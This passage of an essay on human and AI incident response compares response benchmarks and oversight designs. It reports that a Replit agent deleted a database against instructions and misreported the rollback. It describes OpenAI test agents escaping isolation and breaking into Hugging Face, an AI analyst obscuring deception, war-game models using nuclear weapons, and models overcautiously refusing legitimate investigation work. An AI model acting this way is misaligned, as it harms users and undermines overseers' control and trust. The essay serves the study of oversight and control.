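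In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had already tried these changes on an earlier model, as the title *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* suggests. The changes give the model no hints about any game, and a person also remembers why they made their last move, so the adapted setup seems the fairer comparison with people. The standard result still matters because it shows how much the ability to improvise depends on memory. An AI responder may become much less capable if an engineer restarts it halfway through an incident and wipes its reasoning.

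Ten members of the public, chosen without regard to skill at puzzles, tried each game. At least two of them finished each one, which is all the foundation means when it says that people can solve every game, and many games had six or more successful players. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The best AI is therefore now better than a typical person at handling this kind of novelty. It also cost more in September, roughly $340 a game compared with $13 for a tester before bonuses, but few companies would object to paying $340 to end an outage.

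The way Astra played also bears on the argument by Eisenberg and colleagues that a statistical model can't replace its own structure. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote compact rules for each game in its own shorthand. In a separate test that let it write programs, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It repeatedly rebuilt its theory of the game, starting with a pathfinding program, then adding rules for combat, then modelling the patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Its underlying training stayed the same, so it may hold other assumptions that it can't revise, but the same could be said of people.

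### What the games leave out

Conditions in ARC-AGI-3 are much easier than in an emergency. The game does not change until the player acts, so a player can think for an hour about a single key press. The same action in the same state always has the same result. Every game can be won, and a bad move does little more than reduce the player's efficiency. Players also never have to return to a level they have completed, whereas an engineer who restores a database may find six hours later that a backup job has copied damaged records over the good ones.

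The player also works alone and doesn't have to find out what another team has tried or persuade colleagues to follow a strange plan, which Wagner Dodge failed to do at Mann Gulch. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent how complex and open-ended the real world is. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive but said the key question was how robustly it can model new situations. He expects many problems in open-ended tasks.

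These games are also not fundamental surprises in the strict sense, since a designer thought of each one. But they are new to the player, and an overseer who meets a failure for the first time is in a similar position.

Responders also need to know what people want from them. Mowshowitz thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score, can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and often goes beyond its task. This is one writer's impression, supported by mostly negative feedback from other users. But he also quotes a test of professional tasks in which Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, against 9.3% for the next best model, partly because it asked for permission before acting. The evidence is mixed, but the skill matters because an agent without it might get a hospital's booking system running again by deleting the appointments that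 had jammed it.

### Repairing broken computer systems

Tests of site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running, come closer to what an AI overseer would have to do. Researchers set up a service, break something and ask an AI agent to find or repair the fault. Early results were poor. In OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark in which models must identify the cause of a failure from recorded data, the best model was right about one time in nine. In ITBench, from the same year, agents resolved fewer than one in seven of its reliability problems.

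Some early benchmarks were also easy to pass. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incident-Arena* that ITBench counts a problem as solved when the alert clears, and that AIOpsLab, another 2025 benchmark, requires only that every service is up afterwards. An agent could pass either test and still leave the service badly damaged in some other way.

Agents had improved a great deal by May 2026. In *SREGym* (2026), which uses live test systems, they correctly diagnosed between 38% and 73% of the faults, depending on the model and the software around it, and repaired between 40% and 79%. Adding unrelated disturbances made every agent worse at diagnosis. Repair held up better, because an agent with a wrong theory could often see that its fix hadn't worked and try something else. Stratus, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most successful at repair. It could undo a failed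 attempt and start again.

*Incident-Arena*, from October 2026, has a stricter test. Fu and colleagues wrote 20 problems for two real business applications and a detailed imitation of the messaging service Slack. An agent has up to an hour to solve each problem. Customer traffic then continues for three minutes while the test software measures speed and errors. The software also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent hasn't lost data or changed anything it shouldn't have. For example, an agent that empties a blocked queue to end delays will fail.

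The best agent passed 64.3% of the time. The others' failures included finding the wrong fault, repairing only part of the damage and breaking something else. Occasionally a model refused the work because its safeguards against hacking wrongly flagged the repair as an attack. Trying again usually helped, but a company that depends on an AI responder would want to know about these refusals before an emergency.

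In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the problems overlap, as they did during Amazon's outage. About 60 faults arrive within an hour, and around six are active at any moment. The agent isn't told when something goes wrong and has to work from a stream of alerts. Each fault ends by itself after four to twelve minutes. The agent gets a third of the credit for connecting the alerts to the right incident, a third for then naming the cause, and a third for repairing the fault before it ends. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often identified faults but almost never repaired them in time.

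| Benchmark | Published | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SREGym* | May 2026 | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 79% |
| *SRE-Marathon* | September 2026 | Grouping alerts, finding causes and repairing about 60 overlapping faults | 41 points out of 100 |
| *Incident-Arena* | October 2026 | The repair lasts and harms nothing else | 64% |

The agents scored low in *SRE-Marathon*, but people might not do better. Amazon's engineers took about 50 minutes to identify the first problem in their outage, and most of the faults in this test would have ended by then. Tian and colleagues also ran their agents on only two models. One of them, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest scores in *SREGym*, so a stronger model might well improve the result.

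Few human results are available, but Fu and colleagues cite a comparison in which humans did far better than AI. In DBA-Bench, another 2026 benchmark, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems and the best automated method repaired 17.9%.

In ARC-AGI-3, the best AI beat typical people at games that neither had seen before. In DBA-Bench, people beat AI at database faults, which administrators deal with for a living. This pattern challenges the response-first proposal, under which people should have the advantage when a problem is new. The two tests differ in too many ways to settle the matter. For example, ARC-AGI-3 used members of the public while DBA-Bench used experts, and the best automated method in DBA-Bench may not have used the best model of late 2026. But the results suggest that novelty may no longer be AI's main weakness as a responder.

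The difficulty may be acting safely. A database repair fails if it damages something else, while a player in ARC-AGI-3 can make mistakes and keep playing. Other results that Fu and colleagues cite suggest the same. In one study, agents responded with an invalid recovery action to between 40% and 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. In another, coding agents with vague instructions touched things they weren't supposed to in more than half of their runs. The high repair scores in *SREGym* don't contradict this, since that benchmark doesn't grade harm to the rest of the system.

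Most of these faults are new examples of known kinds. Tian and colleagues draw theirs from a catalogue of 700, in proportions that match the records of a large cloud service, where code bugs caused 27% of serious incidents. Fu and colleagues wrote new faults so that an agent can't remember the answer, and blocked the websites where it might look up the original code. An engineer would still recognise a wrong setting or an overloaded queue. Someone has to think of a problem before they can test anyone on it, which is also true of the forecasting tournaments in which AI has drawn level with professionals.

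Companies have published little about how their AI responders perform on live services, and most of it concerns diagnosis. In 2024 Meta said that its own system had identified the cause of 42% of past incidents in one part of its code at the start of an investigation. In December 2025 Amazon estimated that an agent it had built and used internally had found the cause in more than 86% of cases. A company would need better evidence before letting the same agent make repairs unsupervised, because a wrong repair can cause another outage, while an engineer can easily ignore a wrong diagnosis.

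### Simulated international crises

We can test whether a repaired server works, but in many crises even experts disagree about what a good response would be. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues published an experiment in which 214 national security experts and several language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts worked in teams, the models simulated teams, and both chose from the same military and diplomatic actions.

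The models and the experts made similar choices overall, but they differed on particular actions and on how much violence was appropriate. Results also depended on which model was used and on whether it decided directly or first wrote out a discussion between the players. In those discussions, the imaginary players agreed far too readily. Telling a model that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its decisions. The discussions only resembled a real team's arguments, which can expose a bad plan.

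The models in that experiment are now very old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in early 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. The models bluffed, reasoned about what their opponent believed and judged how well they could predict it. They used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all the games. When they were losing, they sometimes reduced the violence, but they never gave way.

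Payne's games had no human players, so his results can't show that experts would have escalated less in the same games. The models may also have treated the exercise as a contest to win, as many people do in war games. Still, they came up with many ideas in an unfamiliar and fast-changing situation. Their choices are worrying, and a company that tests an AI responder only on whether it can find a solution would miss this problem.

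### A closed freeway

AI systems can also fail at tasks people would find easy. In autumn 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune described the incident that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo says the cars hit nothing and hurt nobody.

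Roadworks are hardly a fundamental surprise. A driver who had never seen this closure would still have understood why the patrol cars were there and waited behind them. At least one of Waymo's cars apparently did not link the patrol cars to the closure. The foundation deliberately kept human conventions of this sort out of ARC-AGI-3, so a high score on it is little evidence of whether a system would have understood the scene.

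In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Nearly all of those miles were ordinary driving, so the figure can't show how the cars behave in the rare situations where an overseer would be most useful. The freeway incident doesn't refute the results for language models, because Waymo's driving software is a different kind of system and has to act within seconds. A company that wants to use an AI responder will have to test it in the setting where it will work.

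### When the responder has the same blind spot

Several of the cars on the freeway made the same mistake, as expected of cars running the same software. A similar problem arises when one AI system must handle another's failure. Suppose an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice and starts paying the wrong account. An AI responder then reads the agent's records, including the invoice. If both run on the same model, the hidden instruction may work on the responder too. Even if it doesn't, the responder may find the agent's reasoning convincing because it would have reasoned the same way.

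Language models share many of their errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only 33% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models made highly similar mistakes even when they came from different companies, so buying the responder from another company may help less than one would hope.

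The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models grading other models' answers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. An AI responder judging whether an agent's actions were reasonable could have the same bias.

These studies used exam questions and similar tasks. Nobody seems to have measured how often an AI responder misses a real failure because it shares training with the system that caused it. The effect could be smaller in an incident, where the responder can see the damage, such as money missing after a payment that it would also have approved.

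Backups can also fail together because of how engineers connect them. Woods (2025), in *Risks Out-of-Control When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, summarises a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. They found that automated systems could mask each other's faults, or compensate for them until the aircraft was in an unusual state that made recovery harder for the crew. Systems designed as separate backups could depend on each other and so fail together. The incidents and accidents did not involve language models, but an AI responder that gets all its information from the agent that failed has the same weakness, whoever trained it.

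People's errors aren't independent either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program to the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. In 1,255 of those cases two or more programs failed together, far more than chance would explain, evidently because different people find the same parts of a problem hard.

To back up an AI system, though, people mainly need to make different mistakes from it, and some evidence suggests they do. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors that people and image-recognition systems made on the same pictures. The systems' errors overlapped heavily with one another, even when their designs differed, but overlapped with people's errors only slightly more than chance would predict. The overlap with people's errors grew in later systems trained on much more data, but it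 was still well below the overlap between people. Language models learn largely from human writing, so their mistakes may be closer to ours than the image systems' were.

A less skilled person can be a better backup for an AI than a second AI if the person tends to fail in different incidents. Suppose an AI fails to resolve 10% of incidents, and an equally skilled second AI would also fail in half of those. Using both leaves 5% of incidents unresolved. If the backup is instead a person who fails in 30% of incidents, independently of the AI, only 3% are left unresolved. Both figures assume that somebody notices when the first attempt has failed and that there is time for a second.

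People lose this advantage if they see the incident only through the AI's account. To make an independent judgment, an engineer has to look at the raw logs and the affected systems herself and know them well enough to understand what she sees.

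## What if the harm cannot be undone by the time anyone responds?

Some harm is irreversible. Engineers can restore a deleted file from a copy, but no one can make a stranger forget a secret or bring a dead patient back to life. A good responder, whether a person or an AI, is useful only while there is still something to save, so to prevent irreversible harm, people have to finish responding before it happens.

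### The timing condition

Response can prevent an irreversible harm only if:

**time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible**

Suppose an agent pays a large sum into the wrong account at 9 a.m., and the bank can recall payments until 5 p.m. If a clerk notices the mistake at 2 p.m., managers take two hours to agree on a recall, and the bank needs half an hour to carry it out, the company gets the money back with 30 minutes to spare. If the manager who has to approve the recall is in a meeting for an extra hour, the bank can't finish until 5:30 p.m., which is too late to recover the money.

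Skill at responding mostly shortens the time it takes to decide and act. If the clerk doesn't notice the problem until the next morning, even a team that could decide and act instantly would be too late. The case for putting people into response rests mostly on how well they improvise, but they can't start improvising until somebody notices that something is wrong.

The other two steps can fail just as badly. Knight Capital's staff saw the trouble almost at once but left the router connected for 45 minutes while they looked for the cause. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 decided correctly to use the cut-out switches, but then couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand.

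Responders to a new kind of failure usually don't know how long they have, either. The bank prints its cutoff in its terms, but responders can't look up the cutoff for a failure nobody has thought of. They may therefore spend an hour gathering facts when they had only ten minutes to act.

Responders can have more time if somebody sets up safeguards before the failure, such as a backup, a delay before payments go out, or an automatic pause like the five-second trading halt of 2010.

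### A deleted database that came back

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want. According to Lemkin's posts, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, wouldn't work, but it did work when Lemkin tried it.

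The deletion happened too quickly for anyone to stop it once it had started. The loss was reversible only because Replit had kept earlier versions of the data, so Lemkin had at least as long as Replit kept those versions to restore the data.

He easily detected the failure, but the agent's false report could easily have led him to the wrong decision. If he had believed it, he might have spent weeks re-entering the records by hand while the saved versions expired. The agent may have been wrong about how Replit works rather than trying to deceive him. Either way, a responder who hears from an agent that the damage is permanent should check before giving up. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

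### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, agents at OpenAI caused a much more serious incident. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and was running the agents in what it believed was an isolated environment. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Some got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, because they inferred it might hold the test's answers. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents joined the attack.

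The technical report that OpenAI published that August describes several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action |
| June 27 | A security alert led them to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
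| July 5 | After an outage, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the known holes, and cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 8 to 13 | Nothing, while agents got online again and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | They began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
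| July 20 | Login credentials in their files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | They told Hugging Face |

People detected the problem on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and could have stopped it, but they judged that they didn't need to. This may have seemed reasonable at the time, because signs of hacking are normal in a test of hacking. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Still, if the staff had decided to step in, they would have had far more time than they needed.

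The responders of June 27 had found the agents' improvised message board, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it or understand its significance. For the timing condition, an organisation hasn't detected a failure until somebody who can stop it knows about it.

Staff responded competently on July 5, taking the service offline that day and getting a rebuilt version running within hours. But they had fixed only the route the agents had used. By just after midnight on July 8, the agents were online again, and they went on to exploit a different flaw that nobody had known about. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake in 2011, when it fixed one cause of bad orders and left the others alone.

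An opinion piece in CyberScoop describes a breach as a race between attacker and defender, and argues that human approval steps slow the defender down. At OpenAI, though, most of the delay came before anyone asked for approval, because staff either had not seen the agents' activity or had not thought it serious enough to stop.

### What Hugging Face could and couldn't undo

The agents first got secrets out of Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday, July 11. They ran their first commands there that afternoon, and within 13 hours they had administrator powers over several systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. The agents were therefore inside for about 58 hours.

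Hugging Face had a good detection system, but it didn't work in time when the company was attacked. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with spotting the attack. Several of the company's security tools had produced signals during the weekend. noze reports that nobody escalated them with the right urgency, while TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the monitoring system connected them but failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

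After that, the response went well. Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and fixed the security holes. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with the test. The agents had also downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code, and the company couldn't undo the copying. This mattered less than it might have, because the agents belonged to a company willing to cooperate.

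Hugging Face was also lucky that the agents were looking for answers rather than trying to destroy data. Adrien Carreira, one of its engineers, said that whenever an agent made a destructive request to the company's cloud systems, it requested only a simulation (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The agents had administrator powers for more than a day before anyone cut them off. If they had used those powers to destroy data, only backups out of their reach could have saved the company, so its recovery is weak evidence that its response was fast enough.

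OpenAI was slower, connecting its agents with the break-in nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's servers and four days after Hugging Face had publicly announced the attack. The alert that led to the discovery came from a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face's investigation had found traces of OpenAI, so Hugging Face would probably have made the connection eventually. After the July 19 alert, staff still took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of more of OpenAI's machines.

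### What nobody had planned for

Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, so it wasn't a fundamental surprise in the strict sense. People had predicted that capable agents might break rules to reach a goal. But OpenAI hadn't planned for hundreds of agents on separate tasks sharing tools and discoveries. It blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were among those 198. The test's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible, so anticipation could have removed at least one part of that combination.

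While responding to the attack, Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to help analyse it. The models unexpectedly refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. The improvisation worked, but it depended on an alternative that somebody else had already built.

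The independent investigators also depended on AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They had so many records to read that they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, one of which had taken part in the incident. They report that one AI analyst described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear, in a footnote that readers discuss under the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. A monitor that did the same could delay detection even if it read everything. The investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, so OpenAI is the only source for what staff saw in May and did on July 19.

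OpenAI has since set limits on two of the times in the condition. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something worrying. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

That estimate was made in hindsight, and an earlier alert wouldn't have helped if the staff had dismissed it as they did in June. The new default is probably the more valuable change. The June alert was real, so nobody could have shown it was false, and under the new rule the run should have stopped.

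### Harms that allow no second attempt

OpenAI, Hugging Face and Replit all survived and changed their systems afterwards. Trial and error can't work for a harm that destroys whoever would have learned from it.

Even Wildavsky accepted that anticipation is sometimes necessary. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society so fragile that a small error could spread into catastrophe, and wrote that it would have to anticipate the difficulties it couldn't recover from. It could go wrong by omission, missing a disaster it could have avoided, or by exhaustion, spending its resources on disasters that never came.

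This exception is a bigger problem for the response-first proposal than it first appears, because before people leave a danger to response, someone has to predict that they could recover from it. Nobody can make that prediction directly for a failure nobody has conceived of, but people can at least ask what an agent is able to reach. An agent that can change only copies of the data can't destroy the originals, whatever else goes wrong, but only as long as the barrier holds, and at OpenAI it didn't.

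Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, distinguishes "endurable" harms, from which people can recover, from "terminal" ones. For one person, a stolen car is an endurable harm and death is a terminal one. An existential risk threatens a terminal harm to everyone, one that would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could achieve. One of his examples is a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that destroys humanity in pursuit of a mistaken goal. He argues that seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is "unworkable" for such risks, and that people need the foresight to anticipate new types of threat and the will to pay for prevention.

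Part of this argument is nearly impossible to dispute, because humanity could not learn from its own extinction. But Bostrom combines learning from a disaster with limiting its damage, and limiting the damage may still be possible. If an AI needed months to gather money, computers and influence before it could do terminal harm, people who noticed in the first month could stop it. The timing condition can therefore hold even for an existential risk, as long as a visible stage comes first. It fails if the dangerous stage is very fast, or if the AI hides what it is doing until it is too late to respond.

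Preventive action is also hard to plan against a threat that nobody has thought of. Bostrom's own list of risks includes a category for "something unforeseen", since he thinks it foolish to assume that people have already imagined every serious risk, but he doesn't explain how to prevent such a risk. Limiting what AI systems can reach may be the closest available measure.

A high success rate also means much less when a single failure can destroy the company. If responders contain 99 of every 100 incidents, a company that has 100 a year will fail to contain about one. That is an excellent record if each failure loses a day's business, but if any failure would destroy the company, it probably won't last more than a few years.

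### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic AI risk. They expect AI to change society as electricity did, through slow adoption by organisations that learn as they go. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will come "over decades". On that view, people will see and correct many smaller failures before any AI system can cause a terminal one.

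"AI as Normal Technology" discusses accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, which means an AI pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. It considers catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of these, partly because an AI would have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone gave it power over important ones. It also argues that drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never exist would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This argument extends Wildavsky and Weiner's error of exhaustion by claiming that the precautions themselves do harm.

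In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life, so how much a country benefits from AI will depend partly on how well it copes with them. The harms he has in mind disrupt a society and recur. A society with frequent incidents certainly needs people who are good at response, and it would be foolish to neglect them just because a worse kind of harm is possible.

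The two sides mostly have different harms in mind. Bostrom is concerned with a single unrecoverable disaster, while advocates of resilience are concerned with a long series of bad but survivable incidents. Both would probably agree that a response can help after an outage but not after extinction. They disagree about how likely an unrecoverable disaster is to happen before smaller failures have taught people how to prevent it, and about how much is lost by guarding against a danger that isn't real.

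The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. TechTrenches reports that the company considered the weaknesses familiar and thought a capable human attacker could have found them. One was a shared account that somebody had mistakenly given far too many permissions. As advocates of resilience would expect, ordinary security work would have made the attack much harder, and that work would have been worth doing whatever one believes about superintelligence.

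But the incident counts against the idea that AI will get power only after it has earned people's trust. Nobody gave these agents access to Hugging Face. An internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the attack, so the slow adoption of AI by businesses offered no protection. The agents also went from their first command to administrator powers in less than a day, so people can have very little time to respond to a particular incident even when AI is changing the economy slowly.

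One of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This is a personal judgment, and nobody can know whether it is right. If the next serious incident is also recoverable, the resilience strategy will get another chance to work. But relying on that means predicting that mild failures will come before severe ones.

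### Preparing to lose control

A third group of researchers accepts that prevention may fail and asks what governments should prepare. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) criticizes work on loss of control for concentrating almost entirely on prevention. He divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing immediately in restricting what an AI could attack. He calls this resilience, but all of it has to happen before the incident because nobody could regain control afterwards.

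*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) also grades losses of control by how severe they are and how long they last. It suggests limiting where companies deploy an AI, what tools it can use and what it has permission to do. These limits don't depend on predicting exactly why the AI will misbehave.

Even emergency response plans include a lot of prevention. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, recommends better protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The timing condition explains why. A developer can shut down a model on its own computers, but if someone copies the weights elsewhere, the developer may never find every copy. A leak of weights may therefore have to be stopped before the copying finishes.

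Governments have started to plan for such emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a US exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a "Robot Insurgency".

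Rehearsals like this can shorten the time to decide, because officials learn whom to call and what they are allowed to order. They do much less to shorten the time to detect. An exercise normally begins when somebody tells the players there is an emergency, but OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face for more than two days before anyone at OpenAI knew there was one. A harder exercise would begin earlier, with a real alert somewhere in a week of ordinary ones, and the organizers would count the hours until someone asked to stop the system.

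## Which oversight designs does the evidence support?

An early alert helps only if the people who receive it can act on it. The evidence best supports a mixture of designs, in which people set limits in advance, software pauses agents that cross them, and AI makes reversible repairs. People then decide when to restart the agents and whether to allow the few irreversible actions. This is a judgment based on separate pieces of evidence, because no study seems to have compared the main designs on the same agents.

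| Design | What people have to do | What would defeat it | Mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of every action | Judge each action before the agent takes it | Too many actions, or harmless-looking steps that add up to something dangerous | Anticipation |
| Automatic pause, human restart | Choose a limit beforehand, then decide when it is safe to resume | Harm that stays below the limit, or a restart before anyone has found the cause | Both |
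| AI responds first and escalates to people | Take over the cases the AI can't handle | An AI that doesn't notice it is failing, or too many escalations at once | Response |
| People set limits, triggers and forbidden actions | Work out what agents could reach and what they must never do | A gap in the limits, or a change that makes them out of date | Anticipation |

### Approving every action

Requiring a person to approve every action would take more reviewers than a large company has. If 1,000 agents each take one action a minute and a reviewer needs 15 seconds to judge each action, the company would need 250 people reviewing at all times. Approval looks like the safest design because the agent can do nothing until a person agrees, but it relies on the reviewer anticipating what each action will do, and people may be bad at this.

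In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often checked every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline answers. The study used four small groups to find ideas for better screens, so it doesn't show how many errors the participants missed.

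Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that an approval step can make an automatic process look as if a human oversees it. This happens when designers include a person as a formality but don't build the system to use that person's judgment. The Citigroup trader who clicked past hundreds of warnings was in much the same position. Manheim and Homewood still think approval can work if designers plan for it carefully and can give a substantive argument that it does.

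In June 2026 Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England gave a speech, *Agents of change*, on AI agents that may soon trade, shop and make payments for their users. She said that relying on a person to be involved in all of an agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic", and that finance might need more sophisticated ways to govern agents and hold someone accountable for them (Breeden, 2026).

Approval makes more sense for actions that are rare, can wait, and would be hard to undo, such as deleting a live database. If only one action in 1,000 needs approval, the 1,000 agents produce one request a minute, and five reviewers could spend almost five minutes on each. But someone has to decide in advance which actions need approval, and an agent may still reach a dangerous result through actions that don't.

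### Pausing automatically and restarting by hand

An automatic pause, for example when an agent spends too much in an hour, leaves people with very little to do during the failure. The trading cases are the best evidence that this can work, because a limit would have stopped Knight Capital's router without anyone having to understand the fault.

These cases are much weaker evidence about the human part of the design. In the flash crash of 2010, the exchange's software restarted trading after five seconds, so nobody had to judge whether restarting was safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff did have to decide whether it was safe to resume their tests. They resumed two days after taking a hijacked service offline, and within about a day the agents were back on the internet by another route.

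People can stop a system without knowing why it failed, but they often need to know the cause to restart it safely. A pause gives them time to find it, but that time is of little use if managers press them to restart sooner. A company could require whoever approves the restart to write down what has changed since the failure, and let the agents resume with fewer permissions at first.

The limit also determines how much work people get. Suppose each of 1,000 agents triggers a false alarm once every 100 hours, and a person needs ten minutes to look into it. That makes ten pauses an hour, which two people can handle. If the company tightens the limit and each agent triggers a false alarm every ten hours, it needs at least 17 people. With so many false alarms, they might well start approving restarts without looking.

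Breeden worries that AI traders may respond alike to the same event and amplify a fall in prices. She suggested that researchers could use simulations to explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across whole markets if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is already working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate which features of AI agents lead them to herd.

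A stop that covers the whole market is sensible, since separate halts in connected shares and funds made trading worse in August 2015. But Breeden was describing a possibility to study. For now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so the Bank has some time to test a stop before it needs one.

### Letting an AI respond first

An AI responder can start work within seconds and handle many incidents at once. People are left with the incidents it can't resolve, which puts them in the position Bainbridge warned about.

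The best agent in the strictest repair benchmark passed 64% of the time. That would be a poor record for an engineer working unsupervised, but it is useful if someone can reverse the failed attempts. A company could let the AI isolate a machine, slow incoming traffic or restore a recent version without approval, but require it to ask before deleting anything. Some risk would remain, because isolating the wrong machine can cause an outage.

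The harder problem is deciding when the AI should call a person. If it decides alone, it may fail to call when it has misunderstood what is wrong, especially if it runs on the same model as the failing agent. Adding a trigger that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment would be safer. For example, if customers are still getting errors after five minutes, software could call an engineer even if the AI reports a fix.

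*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways human oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they notice a bad output and decide whether to override it. In synergy, people and AI together do better than either would alone. A company that plans only for handovers assumes that something will reliably detect the errors.

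### When a person should take control back

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when a person should take control from an agent, how much checking is worth doing, and when to hand control back.

The model assumes that incidents cluster. An agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, then misread the result of that edit. Yan and colleagues count invalid actions and false claims about the project as incidents. In one real session, a coding agent tried to open a script in the wrong place, although it had already found its correct location. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing after having looked at the code containing it.

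With only one kind of incident, the rate equation is:

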